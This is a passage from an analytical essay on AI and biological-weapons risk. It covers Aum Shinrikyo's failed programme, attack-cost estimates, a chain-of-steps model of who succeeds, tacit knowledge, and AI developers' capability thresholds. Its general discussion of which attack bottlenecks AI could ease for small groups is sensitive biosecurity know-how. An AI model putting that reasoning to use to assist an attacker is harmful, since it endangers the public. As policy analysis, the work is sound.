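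The rarity of past attacks is even weaker evidence about the future if conditions change. In one scenario Righetti modelled, AI help raises the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone-wolf attack from 0.15% to 1.0%. The chance of going 25 years without such an epidemic is about 96% at the lower rate and about 78% at the higher one. Even after a nearly sevenfold rise in risk, the next 25 years would probably pass without such an epidemic, as the last 25 did.

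## The case that people who already have skills gain first

Most of the obstacles the sceptics describe are worst for beginners. A working virologist already has the hands-on practice that is hard to learn from a chatbot, and often has a laboratory too. So someone could accept nearly everything Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says about novices and still think AI makes a mass-casualty attack more likely, because it helps people who already have some of the skills and equipment they need. On this third view, trained individuals, mid-sized groups and states will become dangerous before untrained loners do, so it is a mistake to watch mainly for loners.

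Small groups could still be a threat under this view, because a small group can be two or three embittered biologists rather than amateurs.

### Why skill makes a model more useful

According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in a neighbouring field can use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge. Experts in the right field learn less that is fundamentally new, but they can work faster, cover more ground and get help when an experiment fails.

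A model's mistakes add to skilled people's advantage, because a beginner may spend weeks acting on a bad answer that an expert might spot at once. Google and Anthropic both had experts try to get their models to help with biological threats. Transformer's summary of the results was that models generally speed up experts' research but confuse novices, partly by agreeing with them too readily and leaving out detail.

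Specialised tools are harder still for outsiders. The Transformer article's writer, who has a PhD in neuroscience, looked up a protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, but understood little of the results. Claude could have explained the terms, but the writer thought that doing anything with the results would still be exhausting.

Skilled people also tend to have better access. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that insiders can bypass checks on identity and authorisation, which makes safeguards built into a model less effective against them. An organised group can pool its members' skills and equipment, so it can act on information that a lone person could not. States may gain little relative to their existing capabilities, but even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms because they already have specialist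 staff and advanced facilities.

There is little controlled evidence that people who already have skills gain first. OpenAI's early trial found no statistically significant gain for biology PhDs or for undergraduates, and later trials with PhD-level biologists used different tasks from the trials with novices. The Soviet virologists' five years of retraining also suggest that ordinary scientific skill may not be enough.

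### What specialists worry about

Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed in early 2026 were more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices. The article gives the example of a disgruntled virology postdoc, who with AI's help would be more likely to build a biological weapon than an untrained person who wanted to do harm. It names five specialists and does not tally their views, so it indicates informed opinion but is not a survey.

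Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* that safety work concentrates too heavily on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". They add that testing whether a model could help cause a pandemic is a poor guide to whether it could help with a chemical weapon, because the technical steps differ.

Part of the problem is that companies lack the classified intelligence they would need to know who is trying to do what. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it wrote that it had "a limited understanding of the threat actors". Zhang notes that the company also could not confidently rule out that the model might assist "moderately-resourced state programs". This is weak evidence that the model could assist them, but it does show that at least one developer is considering more than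 lone attackers.

### Sandberg and Nelson's chain of steps

The clearest argument for the third view is a mathematical model that Cassidy Nelson and Anders Sandberg built several years before ChatGPT-style tools became common. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) examines whether the many people with few resources or the handful of powerful actors pose the greater biological risk.

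They treat an attack as a chain of N steps, from an actor's intent to a biological event, and the actor has to pass every one. They assume actors' power follows a power law, so most actors are weak and very few are powerful. They also assume the chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. It stays close to zero for the weakest actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off for the strongest.

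If the steps are independent and equally hard, then for a class of actors with the same power:

expected successes = number of actors × (chance of passing one step)^N

This formula has no separate term for willingness because it starts by counting only people who intend to attack.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 weak actors, each with a 20% chance of passing each step, and ten strong actors, each with a 90% chance. If an attack takes seven steps, the weak actors would average about 0.13 successful attacks in total and the strong actors about 4.8. The strong actors would carry out nearly all the successful attacks, even though they are outnumbered a thousand to one. If an attack takes only three steps, the weak actors would average 80 successes and the strong actors about seven.

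Sandberg and Nelson found the same pattern. If a biological event did occur, the perpetrator would probably be a powerful actor, but weaker actors can quickly become more likely as the number of steps required falls. Of the three groups they name, this suggests that bad governments are the most likely perpetrators when there are many steps and biohackers when there are few, with disgruntled postdocs somewhere in between.

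AI can have this effect without removing a step. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) cite the model to argue that making several steps easier effectively shortens the chain. In the example above, if AI doubled the weak actors' chances at four of the seven steps, they would average about two successes and still trail the strong actors. If it doubled their chances at all seven, they would average about 16, more than the ten strong actors could achieve even if all of them succeeded. The model therefore supports the third view while AI helps with only some steps, and Amodei's once it helps with all of them.

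A single very hard step would change the answer again. Sandberg and Nelson found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on what actors can do. If the weak actors in the example could pass one step only once in 100,000 tries, they would average 0.1 successes even if they always passed the other six.

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that anyone trying to make a new biological agent with global consequences faces such a step, and that only a highly resourced actor set on causing harm could get past it. Montague would therefore put less effort into controlling what large numbers of people can access and more into intelligence work to find the few big programmes. But the argument is purely theoretical, and it covers only new agents that could spread worldwide. An attack could kill a great many people without using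 one.

Nobody knows the real values for any of these models. The assumption that the steps are independent is also doubtful, since a group with a good scientist or a good AI model would probably do better at several of them at once.

### Spreading a capability or raising its ceiling

People who disagree about who gains most from AI sometimes mean different things by a gain. Some mean that more people get existing capabilities, while others mean that the most skilled people can do more than before. The Frontier Model Forum points out that spreading an existing capability requires no new biology.

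AI tools that extend what experts can do mostly help people who are already highly skilled. Halstead warns in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that some biological tools could advance the scientific frontier instead of lowering the skill needed for misuse. Researchers have used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses worked, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. No published study has taken a new human pathogen from AI design through to laboratory confirmation. Experts interviewed by Transformer doubted that even the world's best virologists could make a custom pandemic virus with the AI models of early 2026, though one of them, David Manheim, was not sure how far off that was.

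Anthropic's CB-1 threshold is for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold is for one that could replace the rare expert talent needed to develop novel weapons. Anterola and colleagues match CB-1 to a novice with a basic scientific education, and CB-2 to a team with PhDs and laboratory access working on an enhanced or novel agent. A model could cross CB-1 well before CB-2 even if skilled people gain first, because novel weapons are a harder goal. Testing that claim requires comparing novices and skilled people attempting the same thing.

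Amodei worries about both gains, and Transformer quotes his warning that experts "may be enabled to commit even larger-scale destruction than they could before". The two may become harder to separate. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Transformer that he expects people to send biology questions to AI agents, which will run the specialised tools and explain the results in ordinary language. If that happens, capabilities that only experts have at first may soon spread to non-experts.

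### Numbers and coaching

Untrained loners could pose more danger overall because there are more of them, even though a disgruntled postdoc may well be more likely to succeed. In the earlier illustration, 30,000 people had the skills for an attack and AI put an attempt within reach of 100 million. Suppose the two groups were equally willing to try, and every skilled attempt succeeded. The unskilled would account for more successes if more than three in every 10,000 of their attempts worked. A defender of the third view could answer that the skilled attacks might be far deadlier, which is why the ceiling matters.

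Equal willingness is only an assumption. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity of past attacks mostly to technological limits and says that many people would be motivated if the means were widely available. Similarly, in Righetti's model, AI help draws in more would-be attackers only among people without doctorates.

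AI that teaches novices well enough could also shrink the experts' lead. CSIS observes that terrorists are not usually elite scientists or engineers, so they get less out of frontier technology. But it also notes that one of AI's greatest benefits is letting less-trained people do work once reserved for experts.

In the Active Site trial, AI gave novices no significant advantage in the laboratory. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports on an analysis of the participants' chats by SecureBio and RAND. The mid-2025 models had often given incorrect advice, and 2026 models were more accurate, so some of the novices' failures may have been due to the models. Much of skilled users' advantage over novices comes from being able to catch a model's errors, and this ability matters less as errors become rarer.

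In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that some biological misuse would take only foundational skills, so biosecurity professionals should not count on inexperience to prevent it. They wrote the paper with colleagues at SecureBio who together have about 60 years of laboratory experience. The argument may be right, but a novice who gets correct advice still has to carry it out.

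### What would settle it

The two sides expect different things as models improve:

| Evidence | If skilled people stay ahead | If novices catch up |
|---|---|---|
| The same laboratory task, given to people with different levels of training | Trained people succeed with AI while most novices still fail | The gap narrows with each generation of models |
| Models that make fewer mistakes | Novices write better plans but do little better at physical work | Novices improve at physical work too |
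| Serious attempts that come to light | Nearly all involve trained people or well-equipped groups | A growing share involve people with no training |

The sceptics would expect AI to make little difference to either group's success in carrying out an attack.

Even a well-run trial can't show which of these predictions is right if it recruits only novices. Researchers would need to give the same task and model to novices, biology graduates and experienced laboratory scientists, each with a comparison group that had no AI, and then repeat the trial with newer models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends reporting results separately for each type of user, and measuring physical work and recovery from failure separately from planning. That would show whether novices were catching up in laboratory work or only in planning.

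Real cases are harder to interpret. The five that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involved scientists (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*), as the third view predicts. But scientists ask far more advanced biology questions than anyone else, so they would probably make up most of any such list even if novices were catching up.

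## What past attacks and weapons programmes cost, and what AI changes in the bill

To judge how far AI lowers the cost of an attack, it helps to know what attacks have cost so far. Historians and investigators have published totals for a few weapons programmes and for one very deadly plot. Righetti collected these:

| Who spent it, and on what | Total | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa, biological weapons | about $30 million | price year not given |
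| Iraq, biological weapons | about $80 million | price year not given |
| United States, biological weapons | about $700 million | price year not given |
| Soviet Union, biological weapons | about $35 billion | price year not given |
| Aum Shinrikyo, all weapons of mass destruction | about $60 million | recent prices |
| Al-Qaeda, the September 11 plot | about $900,000 | recent prices |

The four state totals come from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons*, and Righetti does not mark them as adjusted for inflation. That could matter a lot for the older programmes. The American one ran from 1943 to 1969, and prices have risen almost ninefold since it closed, so $700 million in the money of the time would be more than $6 billion now. The Soviet total is also uncertain because the state set prices and wages, which makes any conversion into dollars partly guesswork. The Soviet programme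 surely cost far more than the others, but the figures are too uncertain to conclude that it cost fifty times as much as the American one.

Righetti did adjust the September 11 figure for inflation. The staff of the 9/11 Commission estimated that the plot cost $400,000 to $500,000, and American prices have risen by about four-fifths since 2001, so Righetti's $900,000 matches the upper end of their range. Righetti also puts al-Qaeda's income at $30 million a year and labels it as adjusted, but that is the commission's unadjusted number. In today's money it would be nearer $55 million.

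Aum Shinrikyo's $60 million is equivalent to a little under $30 million in 1995 dollars. The figure covers both chemical and biological weapons, so it isn't strictly comparable with the state totals, but a private religious group still spent about as much as a small state programme.

### Why the totals do not predict deaths

The Soviet Union spent the most by a wide margin, and the best-known deaths from its programme came from an accident in 1979, when a military site in Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax and killed at least 66 Soviet citizens. The United States closed its programme without using the weapons in war. Iraq never used its biological weapons. It killed thousands of people with chemical weapons, but the $80 million does not cover those. Rhodesia, a poor and isolated state missing from the list of totals, killed hundreds of African nationalists with its chemical and biological programme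 in the 1970s, according to Righetti. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists concludes that no deliberate use of disease has ever had a major effect on a conflict.

Governments often build weapons to deter or match an enemy, so an unused stockpile may have done what its owners wanted. The state programmes are therefore weak evidence of what the same money would buy for people who simply wanted to kill.

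Aum and al-Qaeda both wanted to kill. Aum spent about $60 million on weapons, and its two nerve gas attacks on the public killed 22 people. The September 11 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 with $900,000, but that figure understates what the attack cost because it covers only the operation. Al-Qaeda had also spent years and many millions of dollars on training camps and on finding people willing to die, and the plot could not have happened without them.

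The anthrax letters of 2001 have a similar hidden cost. The suspect, Bruce Ivins, worked in an American biodefence laboratory, so his employer had already paid for his training and equipment. If the FBI was right about him, we can learn almost nothing from his own spending about what an outsider would need.

These totals are what particular organisations spent, including what they wasted, and some leave out what others had already paid for, so none is a minimum price. A group could fail with $60 million or succeed with less.

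### Aum Shinrikyo's money

Aum had more money than it could use well. The most detailed study of its weapons work is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig led for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. According to Fox News, the Japanese authorities gave the researchers rare access to senior members in a Tokyo prison, in interviews that began in 2008. Philipp Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the project, summarises its findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. He notes that nobody seems to have questioned key members in any detail about biological weapons before the project.

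The cult grew out of a yoga studio that Chizuo Matsumoto, a partly blind acupuncturist, opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. He later renamed himself Shoko Asahara and began to predict the end of the world. By 1989 he had about 4,000 followers, and by 1995 about 10,000 in Japan alone. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) put worldwide membership at 40,000 to 60,000, with about three times as many members in Russia as in Japan. That is consistent with 10,000 members in Japan, since another 30,000 in Russia would make 40,000.

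Estimates of Aum's wealth are harder to reconcile. The Senate investigators found more than $1 billion in assets. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Vulnerable to Cult Attacks, Sen. Nunn Says*, Senator Sam Nunn said the cult had gathered about that much by encouraging followers to hand over what they owned. A University of Pittsburgh lecture gives a net worth of about $1.5 billion in March 1995. Righetti's range is lower, at $500 million to $2 billion in recent prices, or very roughly $240 million to $950 million in 1995 dollars. Assets and net worth are different measures, and much of the wealth may have been property, which is hard to value. Bleek counts about two dozen properties in Japan.

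On any of these estimates, Aum spent only a small part of its wealth on weapons. The share was about 12% if the cult was worth $500 million in recent prices, and about 2% if the Pittsburgh figure is right.

Aum spent freely on other things too. It put millions of dollars into Japan's 1990 parliamentary elections and won hardly any votes, a humiliation that seems to have led Asahara to try to start the apocalypse he had been predicting. It bought a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union and land in Australia, where it hoped to find uranium. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, it also signed a three-year contract for radio time in Russia at a reported $800,000 a year, which is more than al-Qaeda later spent on the September 11 plot.

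### Recruits who could not do the work

The cult sought and attracted scientists. Its application forms in Russia reportedly asked people to choose subjects to pursue from a list of 24, and physics, chemistry and biology were the most popular. But most of the educated recruits were young and had little experience. In 1994, when Aum was struggling to get its chemical plant working, it tried to hire experienced Russian chemical-weapons engineers and failed, even though it had a billion dollars.

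Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, had a degree in veterinary medicine and had begun a doctorate in virology, but the programme mostly involved bacteria and their toxins, a different field. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig as saying, when CNAS launched its study, that such work required "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab". Endo didn't have it. The chemical side went better, partly because its staff had relevant training.

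Asahara's inner circle of only about a dozen people carried out the attacks and murders. Ordinary members staffed the production sites, probably often without knowing what they were making. The inner circle was not much larger than a small group, but it could call on thousands of followers for labour, property and cash, which a group of five cannot.

Aum also enforced loyalty with violence. After a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual in 1988, the leaders secretly burned his body. They then killed a friend of his who tried to leave the cult, and later a lawyer for members' families, along with the lawyer's wife and baby son. Each crime made it harder for those involved to leave. A group that needs many participants has to keep all of them from talking, and Aum did this by committing more crimes that the police could discover.

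### Years of failure, then nerve gas

As far as anyone knows, Aum's biological attacks hurt no one. The cult first attempted one in 1990. That autumn, police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police knew nothing about the weapons, but the cult assumed a raid was coming and dismantled its facilities. It did not resume serious work until 1992, so fear of discovery delayed the programme by most of two years.

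It tried again in 1993 and failed again. Neighbours complained of a foul smell, and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. Members accidentally exposed to the cult's products were unharmed. Danzig remarked that terrorist groups can seem "almost laughable" when they fail.

Before the 1990 attacks, Aum members tested their product on mice. The mice showed no ill effects, but the members used it anyway. They already had evidence that it didn't work, so more information would have helped only if someone with authority had been willing to act on it.

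Asahara concluded that American officials had deliberately exaggerated the danger of biological terrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time. Bleek doubts that the officials intended this, but agrees that biological terrorism is harder than people often claim.

Aum then relied on sarin, a nerve agent, which it used to attack the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. Published death tolls for the subway attack differ mainly because some victims died years later. The Pittsburgh lecture gives 12 dead, and Lawfare gives 13 dead and 6,252 injured. A woman left bedridden by the attack died in 2020, bringing the total to 14. The Matsumoto attack killed seven people at first, and an eighth died in 2008 after 14 years in a coma. In 2011, CNAS counted 20 deaths from both attacks, one fewer than these figures imply for that date. The total is now 22, excluding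 people the cult murdered individually.

The Pittsburgh lecture also repeats an estimate that police found enough sarin in raids in 1995 to kill 4.2 million people. Such estimates usually divide the quantity by a lethal dose, which assumes that every dose would reach a different person. The gap between 4.2 million and 14 is a reason not to judge an attack by how much its planners had made or spent.

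### If Aum failed, who could succeed?

Many people in law enforcement and security take comfort from the failure of Aum's biological programme. If a group with money, buildings, educated members and leaders who wanted mass death couldn't do it, they reason, other terrorist groups probably couldn't either. In the years after 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a biohazard suit. Bergen suggests, in an essay for the Combating Terrorism Center, that officials who knew the history of groups like Aum might have been more sceptical that al-Qaeda could mount a large attack with weapons of mass destruction.

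Marshall and Juelich challenged that reasoning in the online journal War on the Rocks on 20 November 2026. (Juelich is the researcher who interviewed former members of Boko Haram about their use of AI.) The two accept that the scientific obstacles were real but say Aum lacked the right expertise and made poor use of what it had. *ИИ и биотерроризм* (Овчинский, 2026) sets out their argument for Russian readers.

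They argue that a weapons programme needs several sciences and more than one kind of engineering, and that one person is unlikely to have mastered them all. Endo gave key tasks to members with no biological training, and others improvised equipment they lacked the engineering skill to build. One commercial machine would have taken two months to arrive, so Asahara told his followers to make their own, which kept breaking down.

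The cult's organisation made this worse. Secrecy kept information from people who needed it. Asahara and other senior members made technical decisions they didn't understand, and rivalry among members encouraged them to put projects into use before anyone had properly checked them.

Al-Qaeda had a similar experience on a smaller scale. It hoped that recruiting a specialist would be a quick and cheap way to get a biological weapon, and found the microbiologist Abdur Rauf Ahmed. He complained that he lacked staff, resources and time, and he was unwilling to do any laboratory work himself.

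Marshall and Juelich are persuasive about Aum, because one badly run cult's failure doesn't mean a better-run group would fail. Adding al-Qaeda makes only two cases. Even if groups with that much backing succeeded half the time, two in a row would fail one time in four. Bleek made a similar point well before chatbots existed, that Aum's troubles had as much to do with its bungling as with the difficulty of the task, and that later groups might be less inept.

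But Bleek also found that even if the cult had overcome the obstacle that most likely stopped it, any of several others could have defeated it. A group that avoided Aum's biggest mistake might still have failed. Aum also failed at biology despite having years in which hardly anyone was watching it, an advantage a successor might not have. The police were slow to act, and a senior American law enforcement official told the Senate investigators that the cult was not even "on our radar screen".

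Marshall and Juelich argue that AI could remove both obstacles, missing knowledge and bad organisation. The claim about knowledge is plausible, because a model can answer questions across many fields and might have filled some of the gaps in Endo's training. Their claim about organisation is weaker. Juelich's interviews do show Boko Haram factions setting up specialised units that use AI to work through complex questions, pass on instructions and improve operations after failures, which is better management than Aum's. But Asahara overruled or ignored people who knew more than he did, and he could have ignored a model's advice just as easily.

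A group of five would have less hierarchy and fewer internal rivals than a cult of thousands, so it might avoid Aum's worst habits without any help from AI. It would also have none of Aum's wealth and labour. Aum's failure is decent evidence that money and enthusiasm are not enough, but we can't infer from it how far a few competent people would get with very little money.

### What a $100,000 virus leaves out

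People who think the cost has already collapsed often cite a Canadian experiment. In 2017 a team of virologists announced that it had made the horsepox virus, which is not known to cause serious illness in people, using about $100,000 worth of ordered DNA. That sum looks small next to the $60 million that Aum spent.

The $100,000 was the price of one purchase by a team that already had most of what it needed. The figure leaves out the scientists' salaries, their years of work with related viruses, a university laboratory with its equipment and safety staff, and the value of being a known institution that suppliers will deal with. The researchers also had no need to hide and were not trying to make a weapon. Their result shows that materials can be a modest part of the total cost for experts who already have everything else, but not that a novice with $100,000 could have done the same.

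AI would do little to reduce the $100,000, since a chatbot does not lower the price of DNA. If AI matters, it will be by replacing some of what that figure leaves out, above all the years of experience.

### The price of a model

AI companies charge business customers by the token, a fragment of text. A million tokens is about 750,000 English words, or several long novels. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models in December 2026, costs $8 per million tokens that a user sends it and $40 per million that it writes. In March 2023, OpenAI charged $30 and $60 for the standard version of GPT-4, which was the best model at the time but far weaker than Claude Fable 5.2.

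The price of any fixed level of ability has fallen much faster. Stanford University's AI Index Report for 2025 tracked the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5, the system behind the first ChatGPT, on a broad test of knowledge. The price fell more than 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that prices fell between about ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. The price of matching GPT-4 on doctoral-level science questions fell about fortyfold a year.

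These falls don't always reduce what people pay. Users tend to move to the newest model instead of paying less for last year's ability. Newer models also write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and agents read and reread large amounts of material, so one job can use far more tokens than it used to. But someone who needs only a fixed level of help will pay less for it every year.

### Salaries beside tokens

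For comparison, a team of ten biochemists at an ordinary American biotechnology company would cost more than $1 million a year in pay alone. The median pay for American biochemists was a little over $100,000 a year in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

Suppose each of the ten used Fable 5.2 heavily instead of asking a colleague, sending it a million tokens and getting 100,000 back every working day. That would cost $12 a day each, or $3,000 over a year of 250 working days. For all ten, it would cost $30,000 a year, about 3% of their pay. If they ran agents that used ten times as many tokens, it would cost $300,000 a year, about 30% of their pay.

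The gap doesn't mean that the company could dismiss its scientists. Their salaries also pay for people who handle samples, notice when something looks odd and repair the equipment. A rough formula shows how much the company could save:

remaining cost = 1 − (share of the budget spent on staff × share of their work that a model replaces)

If staff take 60% of a project's budget and a model does half their work, the project still costs 70% of what it did, plus the price of the model. If the model did all their work, the other 40% would remain, and cutting the model's price from $3,000 to $75 would hardly change the total. Once advice is nearly free, its quality matters much more than further price cuts.

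The formula probably understates the benefit because it counts only the staff that a model replaces and ignores the supplies and time that good advice saves. Aum must have wasted a lot of both, since it produced large amounts of material that did nothing. An adviser who had persuaded the cult to stop might have saved it far more than a scientist's salary.

Salaries may also be the wrong measure for a group like Aum. Many followers gave the cult their savings and labour, so it presumably wasn't paying market wages. It struggled to find experienced people who would join, whatever the pay. Al-Qaeda's specialist did join, but would not do the work. A group doesn't have to win an AI model over to its cause, although the model may refuse a request. For most small groups, having an adviser they don't need to recruit would matter much more than saving on salaries.

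### What AI can make cheaper

AI cuts the cost of advice more than any other cost. Asking a model a question that once needed a specialist costs a few cents, and one model covers many specialities. That suits a programme like Aum's, where one partly trained man had to cover several fields. The value of the advice depends on whether the model is right and whether the user can tell.

AI can also reduce the work of planning. A model can break a project into stages, keep track of what has gone wrong and help different people work from the same instructions, which is apparently how the Boko Haram factions were using it. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* is sceptical about how much this helps, arguing that people overestimate the value of explicit knowledge and underestimate the work of joining the stages of a programme into a system that lasts. A chatbot's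 schedule may help with that work, but somebody still has to make the stages fit together in practice.

Computation is also getting cheaper, and using it takes less skill. Marshall and Juelich describe a project in which Claude, given five instructions in ordinary language, ran 12 specialised design tools and produced hundreds of thousands of candidate molecules meant to bind to scorpion toxins. It narrowed these to a few hundred, and laboratory tests confirmed that 17 of them worked. Much of the computing would once have needed a specialist, but the testing still needed a laboratory and staff.

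### What AI leaves in the bill

Physical work is the clearest example of what AI advice doesn't replace, since someone still has to carry out that advice. Robots and outside laboratories can do some of this work for legitimate customers, but both cost money, and a laboratory may ask what the work is for.

AI doesn't make supplies or premises cheaper, and it doesn't make suppliers willing to sell. The cost of supplies and premises was minor for a group as rich as Aum, but it could stop a group with a few thousand dollars.

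AI can save time when people are stuck on something they don't understand. If a group spends a month working out why a step failed, a good answer might cut that to a day. AI can't do much to shorten the wait for deliveries or for living things to grow. Impatience can also waste the time advice saves, as it did when Asahara refused to wait two months for a machine.

Secrecy may be the part of an attack that AI changes least. A group that consults a model instead of recruiting a specialist still has to work somewhere, buy things and behave normally around neighbours and relatives. Aum tore down its own facilities because of an unrelated arrest, and neighbours called the police about the smell from its headquarters. Better technical advice might have made its weapons work, but it would not have prevented those calls.

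## Whether a model can stand in for a team of experts

A team of experts does more than give advice. Its members judge which problems matter and when to abandon an approach, and they have practised the physical work. They divide the labour so that several jobs go on at once, and they check one another's results. A small group that used a model instead would have to get all of this from the model or do without it.

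Mental work is easy to divide among copies of a model. Each copy has some knowledge of nearly every science, and a user can run many at once, with one reading papers while another analyses data. But three people running a hundred agents still have to do all the physical work themselves.

Checking is harder to replace. Suppose two scientists each miss 30% of the errors in a plan. If they miss errors independently, only 9% will get past both. Two copies of the same model tend to miss the same errors. If each copy also missed 30%, and they missed exactly the same ones, 30% would still get through. Real copies probably fall between these two cases. A colleague in the lab can also see a mistake that the person making it hasn't noticed and so wouldn't mention to a chatbot.

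Judgement is the hardest of these to define or test, and it covers most of what AI companies found lacking in their late-2026 models.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Sceptics think a chatbot can't replace a trained person mainly because of tacit knowledge. The sociologist Harry Collins divides this knowledge into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), and a model is more likely to be able to supply some than others.

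Some knowledge is tacit only because nobody has written it down. People may be keeping it secret, or may not realise that others lack it. In the early 1970s Collins studied British laboratories trying to build a new type of laser, and found that none succeeded by using published articles alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with a laboratory that already had a working one. A model can probably supply a lot of this kind of knowledge, since what one article leaves out may be in a thesis, a manual or an online forum. Jasper Götting of SecureBio made a similar point when he suggested that tacit knowledge may often be scattered information. But a model can't supply what nobody recorded, and its only information about the user's own laboratory is what the user tells or shows it.

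Other knowledge comes from physical practice. Much laboratory skill is like riding a bicycle, which nobody learns by following the equations for balance. A model can coach a learner, look at a photograph of a result and suggest what to practise, which may shorten the learning without replacing it.

Robots could in principle do the physical laboratory work in place of people. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra ran a simulated laboratory with no human guidance once it had started. The task was harmless and would have taken several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate the instruments and recover from mistakes. But the simulation assumed a well-resourced, advanced facility, which a small group in the sense used here would not own.

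Collins's third kind of tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people learn it by taking part. A cyclist in traffic needs balance but also has to know what other road users expect, which differs from country to country. Scientists similarly learn from colleagues which published results to distrust, how good the data need to be and which odd readings matter. Collins thought machines were least likely to acquire this kind of knowledge. Language models complicate his view because they learn from what communities write, including their arguments, and have clearly absorbed some of this knowledge. They still make mistakes that a good colleague would not, such as treating a minor variation on old work as a new idea.

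### How replacing an expert became a formal threshold

AI companies' safety policies include the idea of a model replacing an expert, and they call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches a given level of capability. Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. The higher threshold, CB-2, covers novel weapons, and its wording has changed several times.

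In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". A later version referred instead to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The current wording, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), dates from 26 May 2026. A model now reaches the CB-2 threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main bottleneck in developing novel weapons. With the help of such a model, a well-resourced team could design and deploy a novel weapon without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists.

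Footnotes make this more precise. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top universities. The "small number" of specialists could be in the hundreds. The weapon would have to be capable of harm comparable to that of COVID-19, or worse. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so the threshold doesn't rise as better models become common.

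Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that it made the change "to better track the threat model of concern". Two days later it released Claude Opus 4.8. In the system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic called the change a "clarification of the intent" of the earlier threshold and said that its past arguments for why models had not crossed the old threshold would also work for the new one. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, acknowledges in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that the new wording is more specific, but points out that Anthropic made this judgement alone and that outside reviewers or regulators might disagree.

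Anthropic's claim about its past models is easy to accept if the new threshold is higher, since a model that fell short of the old threshold would also fall short of the new one. It is harder to tell whether a later model would have crossed the old threshold. For example, a model that let an expert team work twice as fast would help that team significantly but would not replace anyone. It might have counted under the old wording but probably would not under the new.

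CB-2 also requires less of a model than its description might suggest. In the definition, the team already has money and trained members, and the model replaces the one specialist they can't recruit. In Righetti's classification, this team would be at least a "somewhat capable group", well above one to five people with less than a million dollars. CB-1 covers people with little training, but only for known weapons. Neither threshold directly addresses whether a model could replace the whole team, which is what a small group would need.

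OpenAI has two comparable levels, High and Critical. Its August 2025 *GPT-5* system card defines High as a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. *AI and Biological Risk*, a 2025 forecast, describes Critical as substantial help for experts in developing novel threats, and treats it as equivalent to Anthropic's upper level at the time. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model also reaches Critical if it can complete the whole process without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment. This criterion comes closer to replacing a full team than anything in Anthropic's policy.

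| Threshold | Who would get the help | What they could then do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Make and use a known weapon | Anthropic treats its strongest models as having reached it |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist | Develop and use a novel weapon | Claude Mythos 5.2 falls short |
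| OpenAI High | Novices | Cause severe biological harm | GPT-6.2 has this rating |
| OpenAI Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model can do everything itself | Develop a novel threat, or complete the process without people | GPT-6.2 falls short |

The upper levels no longer match as well as they did in 2025. OpenAI's Critical level depends on whether a model could enable an expert, while CB-2 now depends on whether it could replace one. A highly capable model that still needed an expert to direct it could therefore be Critical by OpenAI's standard but remain below CB-2.

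### Trials with experts

Results from the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in April 2025, first persuaded many people that models could rival specialists. The test has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, many with images. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their specialities. OpenAI's o3, then the best model, scored 43.8%. By September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached 58%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

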